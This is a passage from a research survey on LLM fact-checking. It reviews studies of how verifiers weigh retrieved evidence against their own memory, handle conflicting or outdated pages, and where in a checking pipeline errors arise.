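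Newer models do much better on the 64 fast-changing questions in Seal-Hard. o3 scored 17.2 percent with search. When Hu and colleagues tested models from 2026 on the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.2 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 54.7 percent. The questions have been public since 2025, so a model could have seen them in training or found the answers online, but that is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

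### One verdict or "conflicting evidence"

Researchers disagree about what a checker should report when its sources conflict. Ge and colleagues want a single verdict that gives more weight to credible sources. AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims checked by journalists, allows a verdict of "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025) lists the other three verdicts as "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence". CONFACT draws some of its claims from AVeriTeC but leaves out those with the "conflicting" label, so it doesn't test whether a model recognises a real dispute.

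The case for a single verdict is that pages often disagree about settled matters. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 of the 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had clearly rated true or false. A checker that answered "conflicting evidence" whenever this happened would withhold a verdict on about a fifth of these claims, or on 9 percent if it counted only the conflicts that people confirmed. It would withhold verdicts more often on recently changed facts, because old pages stay online long after a change. Anyone could also turn a "refuted" verdict into "conflicting evidence" by publishing a false page.

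Forcing a verdict, on the other hand, can misrepresent a question that is unsettled. Cattan and colleagues give the example of whether fasting benefits people with diabetes, on which medical sources differ. Reporting the conflict also gives users back some of the control they have with an ordinary search engine. Yuan, Kong and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking LLM’s Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* that people used to compare search results themselves, whereas an assistant leaves the comparison to the model. If the model resolves the conflict without mentioning it and gets it wrong, the user has no reason to look further.

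Current checkers probably cannot use a "conflicting" verdict well. In the competition described in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2025), the winning team scored 33.17 percent. The score counts a verdict only if the system also found adequate evidence, and it covers all four verdicts, so it doesn't isolate performance on conflicting claims. The rules also limited teams to open models on a single graphics card and about one minute per claim. Cattan and colleagues provide a more direct measure. The best of their five models correctly identified the kind of disagreement for 65.3 percent of questions, and the weakest for 53.1 percent.

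The AVeriTeC label is hard to apply because it covers both conflicting evidence, where sources disagree about a fact, and cherry-picking, where a claim can be accurate but misleads by leaving something out. Neither description fits an old page that contradicts a new one.

When a fact has changed, a single dated verdict is more useful than "conflicting evidence". A checker could report that India is the most populous country as of December 2026 and that older pages name China. It could reserve "conflicting" for cases where current, credible sources disagree about the same question. That verdict would have suited the weeks in 2023 when nobody could say for certain which country was ahead.

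## Experiments that set the verifier's beliefs against the evidence

A verifier can override correct evidence and keep a wrong answer, or over-defer to wrong evidence and give up a right one. In both cases it has only a page that disagrees with its memory, so reducing one error tends to increase the other.

To measure the two errors separately, researchers first record the verifier's prior. They then supply a passage that they know to be right or wrong and see whether the verdict changes.

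### Early tests with altered passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by swapping names. In a passage about the First World War, they changed "The United States declared war on Germany" to "declared war on Taiwan" and asked whom the country had fought. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a memorization ratio:

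M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of answers that give the original name, and p_s is the share that give the substitute. Models trained on news questions gave the original name up to 75 percent of the time, while those trained on a general question set did so up to 20 percent of the time. The ratio rose with model size. Training on altered passages made these errors negligible.

This test counts "Taiwan" as the right answer, although a fact-checker should reject it. The altered passage stands in for a newer document, so the ratio measures how strongly a model resists text that contradicts its training, but it can't show whether the model resists false text more than true text.

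Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that a passage made false by swapping names is easy to dismiss because its other details still point to the original answer. For example, a passage might call London the capital of the USA and then mention the Washington Monument. So they had ChatGPT write complete false passages, including one that describes the royal palace in Néma, the supposed capital of the Kingdom of France. The eight models they tested readily followed such a passage when it was the only evidence, but tended to keep their original answers when the prompt also contained a passage that agreed with their memory.

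A live search often returns a mix of old and current pages. If a verifier learned China as the answer during training, one old article may be enough to confirm that outdated answer, even if the other pages name India.

*ClashEval* (2024) measured both errors in the same models and found over-deference much more common than override in GPT-4o and Claude Opus. When only the model's prior was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's wrong answer 60.8 percent of the time and Claude Opus 31.3 percent. When only the document was right, each model kept its wrong prior about 4 percent of the time.

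### Correction and persistence

Sun and colleagues applied this approach to fact-checking in June 2026. Their test, PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation), starts with claims from PolitiFact, the fact-checking site Snopes and a collection of numerical claims. GPT-4o turned the gold evidence for each claim into false evidence, either by replacing key names and dates or by writing a new passage that pointed to the wrong verdict. Two rates then describe a verifier:

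Correction rate (CR) = share of wrong priors that become right with gold evidence

Persistence rate (PR) = share of right priors that stay right with false evidence

Margin = CR + PR − 1

A perfect verifier has a Margin of +1. A verifier that always follows the evidence has a CR of 1 and a PR of 0, and one that ignores all evidence has the reverse, so both have a Margin of 0. A Margin below zero means that false passages change the verdict more often than correct ones do.

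Each published Margin is the sum of two margins, one for claims on which a model gave the same verdict in every run and one for the rest, so it can range from −2 to +2. For Llama3-8B, the published Margin is −0.661, while pooling all the claims gives −0.36 on the scale of the formula above. The table shows pooled rates calculated from the published results. Its last column comes from a separate set of 3,995 claims about recent events.

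| Model | Right from memory | Correction rate | Persistence rate | Pooled Margin | Recent claims still wrong after evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.2% | 43.5% | 70.2% | +0.14 | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 52.2% | 55.0% | +0.07 | 73.6% |
| Phi-4 | 42.3% | 53.3% | 49.2% | +0.02 | 75.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% | −0.11 | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.7% | 31.8% | 51.0% | −0.17 | 11.5% |
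| GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 27.0% | 39.8% | −0.33 | 44.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 61.3% | 33.7% | 30.7% | −0.36 | 2.7% |

A model's accuracy from memory poorly predicted how it handled evidence. Qwen3-32B was correct far more often from memory than DeepSeek-V3, but it lost about half of its correct verdicts when given false evidence, while DeepSeek-V3 lost 30 percent.

Most of the models were also harder to correct when they gave the same wrong answer consistently. GPT-4o-mini corrected 25 percent of the errors it had made in every run and 58 percent of those on which its answers had varied. For DeepSeek, the figures were 41 and 67 percent. This can make outdated facts hard to correct, because the old answer may have appeared thousands of times in a model's training data, leading the model to repeat it consistently.

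The negative Margins may partly reflect the quality of the passages. GPT-4o wrote the false evidence to bear directly on the claim, whereas some of the gold evidence barely addresses it. For example, one false claim is that Mitt Romney's health care law was bankrupting Massachusetts. The printed gold evidence says that Romney signed the law and that it became a blueprint for federal legislation, but does not mention the state's finances. This gives a model that wrongly judged the claim true little basis for changing its verdict.

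Some of the false evidence is weak too. In one passage, American air strikes in Yemen became strikes on Oman during "President Joe Biden's second term" after names were swapped. A verifier could keep its correct verdict because the passage is about another country. Most models resisted swapped names better than rewritten passages, which fits the earlier finding that models are more likely to follow coherent text. Three annotators reviewed 100 of the false passages and judged that 88 percent supported the wrong verdict, as intended.

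### True claims about recent events

The last column covers the true claims that every model had first called false from memory. Sun and colleagues took them from Wikipedia's daily summaries of current events in 2024 and 2025. After reading the gold evidence, the models still called between 2.67 percent (Llama3-8B) and 75.45 percent (Phi-4) of them false.

Because every claim in the set is true, a verifier that accepts any claim accompanied by a passage would score perfectly. Llama3-8B's other results suggest that such behavior explains much of its low error rate. It had the worst Margin of the seven, and false evidence made it drop about 69 percent of its correct verdicts. But following the evidence can't be the full explanation, since a model that followed every passage would also have a high correction rate. Answering "support" whenever a passage is present would fit the figures better,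 but Sun and colleagues don't report the breakdown needed to confirm it.

Adding false claims about recent events would expose such a habit. Walters and colleagues exposed blanket rejection in a similar way, by pairing each outdated claim with a current one.

The high error rates are also hard to interpret. The prompt allows only "support" or "refute" and tells the model to use both the evidence and its internal knowledge. If the evidence doesn't settle part of a claim, the model can't abstain, and the prompt lets it answer from memory. In one published example, the claim states that Chelsea beat Paris Saint-Germain 3–0 in the final of the 2025 Club World Cup and that Cole Palmer won the Golden Ball. The printed evidence gives the date, the stadium and the two teams, but not the score or the award.

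Another claim combines a hostage video, an air strike in Gaza and three strikes in Lebanon, while the evidence printed with it describes a ceasefire in Lebanon. A careful reader could decline to endorse either claim. Phi-4 and Gemini may have made some of their errors because they had to answer "refute" when "not enough information" was the better answer, in which case the figures overstate how often the models' beliefs override the evidence.

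A model can also accept a recent claim merely because it seems plausible. GPT-4o-mini, whose self-reported knowledge cutoff was October 2023, endorsed from memory a claim that Everton played their last match at Goodison Park on 18 May 2025. It had information about the club's planned move and when seasons usually end, and treated the date as plausible. Sun and colleagues excluded these lucky answers from the set because such answers don't show how a model uses evidence.

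The models in this study date from 2023 to 2025, and several are small. Larger models seem to do better. Within the Llama 3 family, the 70-billion-parameter version had a Margin of 0.50, while the two smallest had negative Margins. The more recent tests by Walters and colleagues are also more encouraging, since two of their three models almost never endorsed an athlete's outdated club when the prompt included the right page.

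### Removing the evidence

A correct verdict can also hide reliance on memory. Deng, Cao and colleagues looked for this in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (September 2026), using a method they call Fact-Ablated Evaluation.

The verifier receives a claim and a list of numbered sentences, and returns a verdict with the sentences that support it. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again with the rest, repeating this process four times. A verifier that relies on evidence should switch to "not enough information" once the relevant sentences are gone. In one example, Llama accepted a claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London and cited the first sentence. After the researchers removed that sentence, Llama kept its verdict and cited another that didn't support the claim.

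If a₀ is the verifier's accuracy with all the sentences and a₁ its accuracy after the first deletion, then

immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁ / a₀

The ideal sensitivity is 100 percent, which means that every correct verdict lapsed immediately. The table gives the results on FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia. The last column shows the same formula applied to accuracy after the fourth deletion.

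| Verifier | Accuracy with all sentences | Immediate sensitivity | Loss after four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2% | 54.9% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 75.2% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2% | 67.0% | 95.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 43.8% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 10.8% | 11.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REAL | 95.7% | 99.1% | 100.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) made Llama more accurate but far less dependent on its evidence. After the first deletion, the fine-tuned model still gave its original verdict on about 86 percent of all claims. Judged by accuracy alone, this version would have ranked first of the six.

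REAL (Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning), the training method that Deng and colleagues propose, shows the model each claim twice. With the full list of sentences, the model learns to give the correct verdict and cite the evidence. With the evidence removed, it learns to answer "not enough information". The quantity that training minimizes is

L = −log P(correct verdict and evidence | claim, all sentences) − log P("not enough information" | claim, remaining sentences)

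The second term penalizes the model for keeping a verdict that nothing in the prompt supports. FEVER's annotators often marked only some of the sentences that settle a claim, so the researchers used three other models to look for more and removed those sentences as well. Otherwise, the training would have penalized correct verdicts based on evidence the annotators had missed.

The behavior carried over to subjects outside the training data. Immediate sensitivity was 92 to 96 percent on claims about science, climate and COVID-19. Accuracy fell little except on the climate claims, where REAL scored 74.9 percent, compared with 84.5 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. These tests contain no claims for which "not enough information" is the right answer, so every abstention made with the full evidence counts as an error.

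The contrast with ordinary fine-tuning is a little unfair for the same reason. Deng and colleagues excluded claims labelled "not enough information" from training, so the ordinary version had no training examples in which it should abstain. Its low sensitivity may come from losing the ability to abstain as well as from relying on memory. Adding ordinary unanswerable claims to the training data might have restored some of the lost sensitivity without REAL.

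A low sensitivity score also doesn't prove that a verdict came from memory. The method deletes only the sentences the verifier cites, and the four untuned models in the table missed 30 to 35 percent of the sentences marked as evidence. A model that cites only one of two good sentences can properly keep its verdict after the first deletion. This probably explains much of Gemini's result, since nearly all of its correct verdicts were gone by the fourth round. Llama-3.1-8B is a clearer case of reliance on memory, because it still had about a third of its accuracy at that point.

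Measurements inside the models offer some support for the memory explanation. As the evidence disappeared, the untuned Llama's hidden states moved closer to those it has when judging a claim from general knowledge alone. They moved less after REAL training. The shift was small on the science claims, and on the climate claims the measurements did not reliably distinguish the two versions.

Removing evidence is also different from contradicting a belief. REAL teaches a verifier to abstain when the population table is missing, but it doesn't test whether the verifier would accept a table that names India when its memory holds China. Most FEVER claims concern settled facts, for which memory and evidence usually agree. REAL also doesn't test whether a model trained this way follows false passages more often, which seems a real risk when training rewards dependence on the text provided.

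### When memory should win

In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) tested how well models resist wrong evidence on questions they can answer on their own. They took questions with answers in Wikidata and gave the models several versions of the relevant records: one correct, one missing a record needed for the answer, one with the answer replaced by a wrong one, and one containing both the right and wrong answers. The question stayed the same across versions, so any change in a model's answer came from the records.

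When given wrong records, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B correctly answered only 8.2 percent of the questions it had answered correctly without any records, and Llama-3.1-8B only 12.0 percent, even though the prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge. Llama gave a wrong answer to 19.9 percent of these questions and abstained on most of the rest. For a fact-checker, abstaining is a much less serious failure than endorsing a falsehood, although the model had the knowledge to answer correctly.

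The models did better when they wrote down what they knew before answering. Pham and Tran had each model write short notes about the facts in the records, repeated this six times and counted how often each note recurred. With the notes in the prompt, Qwen answered 67.0 percent of the same questions correctly and Llama 32.2 percent.

They also tested AdaCAD, a method that pushes a model towards the evidence in proportion to how far the evidence changes its predictions. This made Llama wrong on 69.7 percent of the questions it could answer alone. The size of the change showed that the model and the evidence conflicted, but not which was right. When the records were wrong, AdaCAD gave them an average weight of 0.375 if the model knew the answer and 0.367 if it didn't. With correct records, AdaCAD beat every other method they tested.

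This trade-off follows from the scoring. Suppose a correct verdict earns one point, a wrong one costs a point and an abstention earns nothing. Let π be the share of pages that are right. For any verifier that uses the same rule everywhere, the average score is

S(π) = π × S(right pages) + (1 − π) × S(wrong pages)

A verifier that always follows the page scores 2π − 1, where π is the share of pages that are right. That is 0.8 if 90 percent of the pages are right and −0.8 if only 10 percent are. A verifier that always trusts its memory, which is right 60 percent of the time, scores 0.2 in both cases. Following the page is therefore better only when π is above 0.6. A system that knows π can choose the better rule, but π depends on the subject and the search engine, and the verifier can't determine it from a single page.

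Pham and Tran built a system that takes π as a setting and combines it with the notes and a learned estimate of each answer's reliability. With Qwen, it beat the best competing method by 26 points (on a scale from −100 to 100) when a quarter of the records were right. The advantage shrank as the share of correct records rose, and disappeared when nearly all of them were right.

The system also does poorly when the model's memory is unreliable. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, Qwen was wrong 60 percent of the time on its own. The system scored 2.0 on these questions, compared with 11.4 when Qwen simply read the documents. A verifier's memory is similarly unreliable for facts that changed after training, so these results favour relying on memory only for stable facts.

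Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, argue more broadly for relying on a model's own knowledge. They point out that searches are slow and can return irrelevant text, while a model's hidden states already contain signs of whether a claim is true. Their method, INTRA, trains a simple classifier on each of a model's middle layers and combines the results into one score. They compared it with 17 other methods on nine sets of claims.

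On Llama 3.1, INTRA had an AUROC of 77.7, the same as when the model gave a verdict after reading five search snippets, and took about a twentieth of the computing time. Averaged over three small models, however, the version with search scored 77.5 and INTRA scored 73.3. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, scored 84.0 without search, but the comparison doesn't include GPT-4.1 with search, so it can't show how much a strong model would gain from looking things up.

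None of the nine sets was designed to test facts that changed after training. Many of the claims concern matters such as which country a city is in. For these, a retrieval-free check could save time and catch some bad search results. But it cannot account for changes after training, such as India passing China in population, and the classifier may well keep rating a claim as true for as long as the model is in use if the claim was true throughout the training data.

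### Weighing a page against memory

Bayes' rule shows how reliable a page has to be before it should overrule memory. Suppose that a page names India, the verifier remembers China and one of them is right. Assume also that the two sources err independently and that India and China were equally likely before either was consulted. If the page is right with probability e and the memory with probability m, then

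odds for the page's answer = [e / (1 − e)] × [(1 − m) / m]

A page that is right 90 percent of the time contributes odds of 9 to 1 for its claim, while a contradicting memory that is right 95 percent of the time contributes odds of 19 to 1 against it.

| Page right | Memory right | Odds, page to memory | Probability that the page is right here | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 9 to 19 | 32% | Memory |
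| 90% | 60% | 6 to 1 | 86% | Page |

If a claim is equally likely to be true or false before the verifier weighs either source, it should believe whichever is more reliable, the retrieved page or its own memory. It should therefore trust the same page over a less reliable memory but not over a more reliable one. The practical difficulty is estimating how reliable the page and the memory are for the claim at hand.

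A verifier's average accuracy across all subjects can be very misleading here. Its memory might be right about 95 percent of ordinary facts and still be a poor source on who holds an office. By the earlier estimate for facts that change every two years on average, a model 300 days past its cutoff is right at most 66 percent of the time. At 66 percent, when its memory conflicts with a page that is 90 percent reliable, the odds favour the page by about 4.6 to 1, an 82 percent chance that the page is right. The verifier should follow the page for the office-holder but could reasonably rely on its memory for the capital of France.

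Elbadry and colleagues' classifier, which identifies facts likely to have changed, could in principle make this adjustment. A simpler checker could give memory less weight for whole categories of facts, such as office-holders and prices.

The independence assumption often fails too, because an old web page and an outdated memory may derive from the same articles. If a 90 percent reliable page and a 95 percent reliable memory both give China as the answer, multiplying their odds gives 171 to 1 for China. But if both repeat what was true in 2019, the second source adds little evidence, and this is where the formula is most misleading. It is safest when the sources disagree because of separate mistakes.

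### Choosing the steadier source

Sun and colleagues tried to choose between memory and evidence without estimating either reliability. They assumed that a model answers more consistently when it is working from a good source. Their method asks for a verdict several times without the evidence and several times with it, and records the probability p that the model gives to "true" each time. The uncertainty in one answer is its entropy:

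H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. The instability of a set of answers is then

J = H(average p) − average of H(p)

If the model gives 0.9 every time, the two terms are equal and J is 0. If it gives 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, the average p is 0.5, so the first term is 1. Each answer has an entropy of 0.47, so J is about 0.53. J therefore measures disagreement between runs, not doubt that stays the same from run to run.

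The method subtracts the instability with evidence from the instability without it:

Δ = J(memory) − J(evidence)

The method keeps the verdict from memory only if the evidence makes the answers clearly less consistent, meaning that Δ is at or below a threshold between −0.08 and −0.06. Otherwise, it uses the verdict given with the evidence.

One published example is a claim about how arrests at school affect graduation. From memory, the model supported the claim in all ten runs, with J at 0.0011. The retrieved text was muddled, and when the model used it, the probabilities ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 and J was 0.2239. Δ was about −0.22, so the method discarded the evidence. For a claim about the national debt under President Obama, the model's answers varied when it relied on memory, but with the evidence it refuted the claim in every run, so the method used the evidence.

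This rule works better on muddled passages than on outdated ones. A clearly written article from 2019 that names China could produce perfectly consistent answers, which the method would accept. The rule also can't correct a verifier that consistently overrides the evidence. If the verifier reads a table that names India but answers China every time, its verdict with the evidence is as stable and as wrong as its verdict from memory. In a check on GPT-4o-mini, right and wrong answers were similarly stable without evidence, so consistency didn't indicate that the model remembered correctly. With correct evidence in the prompt, right answers were more stable than wrong ones.

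Sun and colleagues compared the method with up to eight others on six models, using five runs with the evidence and five without. Accuracy is the simple average of the scores on two tests, one with correct evidence and one with false evidence.

| Model | Stability method | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 62.1% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.3% | 61.1% |
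| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.1% | 62.2% |
| Phi-4 | 58.0% | 59.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 57.1% | 50.5% |

The method scored highest on four models, though by only 0.1 points on GPT-4o-mini. Its accuracy of 57 to 63 percent is low for a choice between "support" and "refute", but the test is hard. Half of the evidence is deliberately false, so a verifier that always followed the evidence would score 50 percent.

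The equal weighting matters for applying these results to a real search. Qwen3-32B with the stability method was right 69.1 percent of the time with correct evidence and 56.8 percent with false evidence. If 90 percent of the retrieved evidence were correct, its accuracy would be about 68 percent, while a verifier that followed every passage would reach 90 percent. With sources that good, a developer would gain more from a verifier that reads its evidence accurately than from a rule for when to ignore it.

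## Studies that trace wrong verdicts to a stage

A checker's accuracy score doesn't show whether the search or the verifier needs improvement, because missing evidence and misused evidence lower it by the same amount. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* describes a case in which both the search and the reading succeeded but the final verdict was wrong. The false claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search returned a sentence that refutes the claim, and the verifier's written reasoning correctly concluded that the claim was refuted, but the verifier then entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic check found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to "not enough information".

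Researchers can trace a wrong verdict to a stage by saving the search results, the passages given to the verifier, and its verdict before any automatic correction. They can also rerun a failed case with the right evidence. If the model still fails, better search alone would not have helped.

### Following the evidence to the verdict

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* covers 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0, which adds claims written to fool fact-checking systems, and 100 from AVeriTeC. A small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, judged each claim from at most eight passages. The researchers tested every claim with both a small and a full store of evidence. The small stores held only evidence marked by annotators, about 50 passages for each FEVER set and one to ten short answers for each AVeriTeC claim. Almost any search of such a store finds the right evidence, so most remaining errors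 must arise after retrieval. The full stores held 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for each AVeriTeC claim, a large collection of archived web pages.

They also compared five search controllers, which determine what a checker searches for and when it stops searching. The table lists accuracy on FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC, in that order.

| Controller | How it searches | Accuracy, small stores (%) | Accuracy, full stores (%) | Model calls per claim, small stores |
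|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | Once, using the claim as the query | 81.0 / 74.2 / 65.0 | 62.0 / 57.0 / 36.0 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Gate | Asks the model whether the evidence suffices and searches again if not | 81.0 / 68.8 / 65.0 | 65.0 / 55.9 / 34.0 | 2.1–2.5 |
| Ledger | Writes up to three questions, then follows up on those still open | 81.0 / 69.9 / 64.0 | 63.0 / 57.0 / 37.0 | 4.4–4.6 |
| Dependency | Puts the answer to one question into the next query | 67.0 / 51.6 / 45.0 | not tested | 7.9–9.8 |
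| Agent | Chooses its own searches and which passages to keep | 80.0 / 66.7 / 65.0 | 66.0 / 51.6 / 42.0 | 4.3–7.2 |

With the small stores, the single pass gave the verifier the complete gold evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The other controllers had almost nothing left to find, so their extra calls did not improve accuracy. The dependency controller did much worse, partly because each of its steps must reply in a fixed format and the scoring counts one malformed reply as a failure.

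The single pass still got 78 claims wrong, and the verifier had all the gold evidence for 56 of them. The most common error, with 34 cases, was answering "not enough information" for a claim that annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The gold evidence was complete in 33 of those cases. The verifier itself gave this answer in 15 of the 33. In the other 18, it gave a definite verdict, but automatic validation rules overturned it.

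In many of the 15 abstentions, the verifier demanded an explicit statement where the annotators had accepted an inference. One passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, and the verifier didn't treat this as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. This is defensible, since a film can be both. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence showed that a claim came from a satirical or fabricated source, and the verifier replied that this did not settle whether the event had happened. In another, it failed to divide two given numbers to check a percentage.

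### Rules that overturn correct verdicts

The validation rules exist so that every definite verdict rests on a passage a reader can inspect. If a verdict breaks a rule, the program replaces it with "not enough information". The table shows how each rule affected the single pass's verdicts with the small stores.

| Rule | What it requires | Verdicts replaced | Correct verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts put right |
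|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | The verifier has marked at least one passage as pointing the same way as its verdict | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Coverage | For "supported", the verifier reports that the evidence covers the whole claim | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | Passages that point opposite ways lead to "conflicting evidence", and that verdict has passages on both sides | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Attribution | If the claim contains a word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call confirms who said what and when | 10 | 7 | 1 |

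The rules did little harm to accuracy on the Wikipedia claims, but they reduced the number of correct verdicts on the 100 AVeriTeC claims from 71 to 65. Labeling all 100 claims as refuted would have produced 66 correct verdicts.

The attribution rule caused most of the errors, partly because its trigger was crude. The rule was applied to a claim that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by a certain date, and to another that 35 percent of revenue "goes to states", where it treated "states" as a verb. A developer who saw these cases could easily fix the trigger, but from the accuracy score alone, the problem looked like a verifier that abstained too often.

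The stance rule caught five errors, including the Labor Day one, in which the verifier's reasoning and its marks on the passages supported the right verdict but the verifier entered the opposite one. The rule could only replace these verdicts with an abstention. Taking the verdict from the marks would have corrected all five.

The researchers also gave identical passages to ten models without the attribution rule. The remaining rules removed 57 correct verdicts and produced 22, and the net effect ranged from a gain of four for one model to a loss of 15 for another. A rule's effect therefore depends on how reliably a model fills in the fields that the rule checks. Most abstentions on claims with a definite label, 391 of 476, came from the models themselves, and larger models did not abstain less. The researchers didn't check whether these passages contained all the gold evidence, so some of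 the abstentions may have been justified.

The conflict rule did not remove any correct verdicts from the single pass, but it works poorly for facts that have changed. If the verifier marks an old page naming China as contradicting the claim about India, the rule can withhold a correct verdict, as VeriScore's rule can.

### The same claims against full collections

With the full stores, the single pass lost 19.0 points on FEVER, 17.2 on FEVER 2.0 and 29.0 on AVeriTeC. Worse retrieval explains little of the fall on the Wikipedia claims. Of the 66 FEVER claims that had gold evidence, the verifier received all of that evidence for 54, down from 65, but the checker still got 56 of the 66 right, compared with 57 before. On FEVER 2.0, the number of claims with gold evidence that it got right rose from 44 to 45.

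Nearly all of the loss came from claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information". The checker had been right on 24 of 34 such claims in FEVER and was now right on six. The small stores had nothing on the subject of many of these claims, so abstaining was easy. With all of Wikipedia available, the search found related pages and the verifier gave definite verdicts. Nobody checked whether those verdicts were justified, so the drop reflects less agreement with the labels and may overstate the number of real mistakes.

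Retrieval is a more plausible cause on AVeriTeC. Of the 99 claims whose annotations cite web pages, only 39 had every cited page in their collection, and the verifier received all the cited pages for six. Accuracy fell by 33 points even on those 39 claims, so having a page in the collection did not guarantee that the search would retrieve it. The evidence also changed from annotators' concise answers to raw page text, and the comparison can't separate the effect of this change from that of a larger collection.

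None of the more elaborate controllers recovered the loss. The agent scored 4.0 points above the single pass on FEVER, 5.4 below on FEVER 2.0 and 6.0 above on AVeriTeC, all within the margin of error. The single pass's own accuracy changed by two to five points between two runs, although the verifier received the same request for 292 of the 293 claims. In a repeat with less of this variation, the gate scored one to four points ahead. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent made nearly nine model calls per claim and scored 1.5 points below the single pass, again within the margin of error.

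More searching also created a new way to lose evidence. The agent found the complete gold evidence for 48 FEVER claims but passed it to the verifier for only 43. A larger model might plan its searches and choose passages better than this 9-billion-parameter model.

These experiments hardly test staleness. For the FEVER claims, the checker searches the fixed Wikipedia snapshot supplied with the dataset, so no fact changes between the evidence and the answer key. The AVeriTeC collections are archives, and the study excluded documents published after the claims. The results show where a checker loses evidence about settled matters, but not how often it relies on an old page or outdated memory.

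### Rerunning failed searches

Hu and colleagues used TREKBench-Wild to trace failures on facts that change. It has the same 144 questions as TREKBench-Ctrl, their test with planted documents, but lets models search the live web. Of these questions, 49 come from FreshQA, 64 from SealQA and 31 from InfoDeepSeek, a set designed to require several searches. Search raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 48.6 to 70.1 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 34.0 to 64.6 percent. The researchers then examined these two models' failures with a tool called TREKTrace.

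TREKTrace first checks whether the search results include the gold pages' URLs. If they don't, a language model extracts the key fact from the gold pages and looks for it in the pages the search returned. If the fact is missing there, the model judges whether the queries were aimed at it.

The tool then tests how the model under study uses evidence. It reruns the question with only the gold pages and, if the model succeeds, reruns it with the gold pages mixed into the original search results. These tests lead to four labels:

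| Label | What the tests found |
|---|---|
| Pre-retrieval | The evidence is missing, and the queries were not aimed at it |
| Retrieval | The evidence is missing, although the queries were aimed at it |
| Interpretation | The model fails even with the gold pages alone |
| Distraction | The model succeeds with the gold pages alone but fails when the other pages are present |

The reruns include cases where the search failed, with the missing gold pages added. A case can therefore have two labels, one for a failed search and one for a reasoning problem that better search would have exposed.

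Two human reviewers checked the labels TREKTrace proposed for 94 errors and agreed with them closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.93). The reviewers worked from those labels and the tool's supporting evidence, which may have raised the agreement.

For GPT-5.4, 88.9 percent of the failures were labeled as interpretation or distraction and 27.8 percent as pre-retrieval or retrieval. For Gemini, the figures were 100 and 23.1 percent. Distraction was the main cause, followed by interpretation. These percentages rest on few cases. GPT-5.4 gave 43 wrong answers and Gemini gave 51, but the published rates and significance tests are consistent with totals of only 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini.

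Some of the other answers marked wrong were probably not model errors. Before tracing, the researchers looked for errors in the reference answers and the marking. In 76 percent of these annotation errors, the correct answer had changed, and in another 10 percent, the gold page no longer supported the reference answer. Most of the questions refer to 2025 or 2026, so an answer key for fast-changing facts can go out of date within months.

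The choice of questions favours distraction as an explanation, since 57 of the two models' 94 wrong answers were on SealQA, where ordinary search tends to mislead. TREKTrace also counts a page as retrieved if its address appears in the results, whether or not the model opened it. Since models often answer from snippets, some errors labelled as distraction may involve a page the model never read.

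Results with other search tools suggest that retrieval matters more than the labels imply. When Hu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4's built-in search with Tavily, its accuracy dropped from 70.1 to 41.0 percent, below its score without any search. With DuckDuckGo, it dropped to 36.1 percent. The model's unfamiliarity with the outside tools may explain part of the drop. Both systems whose errors were traced used OpenAI's search, which Gemini reached through an OpenAI model, so the finding that errors arise mainly after retrieval applies to systems whose search already works well.

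### Why the studies disagree about the bottleneck

Hu and colleagues contrast their finding with earlier work attributing failures to retrieval, citing *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026). *Doctor-RAG* tested models with 8 billion parameters on questions that require several facts, using five passages per search from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A larger model sorted their failures into badly formatted answers, faulty reasoning from sufficient evidence, sound queries that returned too little evidence, and misdirected queries.

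Jiao and colleagues write that the failures on one of their three question sets had no "single dominant cause", but their other figures give the retrieval account some support. Their repair method fixed 20.1 percent of all failures. By type, it fixed 39.5 percent of format errors, 24.1 percent of reasoning errors, 17.1 percent of cases where a sound query returned too little, and 13.1 percent of misdirected searches. Together with the published accuracy of the diagnosis for each type, these rates imply that about half of all failures were cases where a sound query returned too little.

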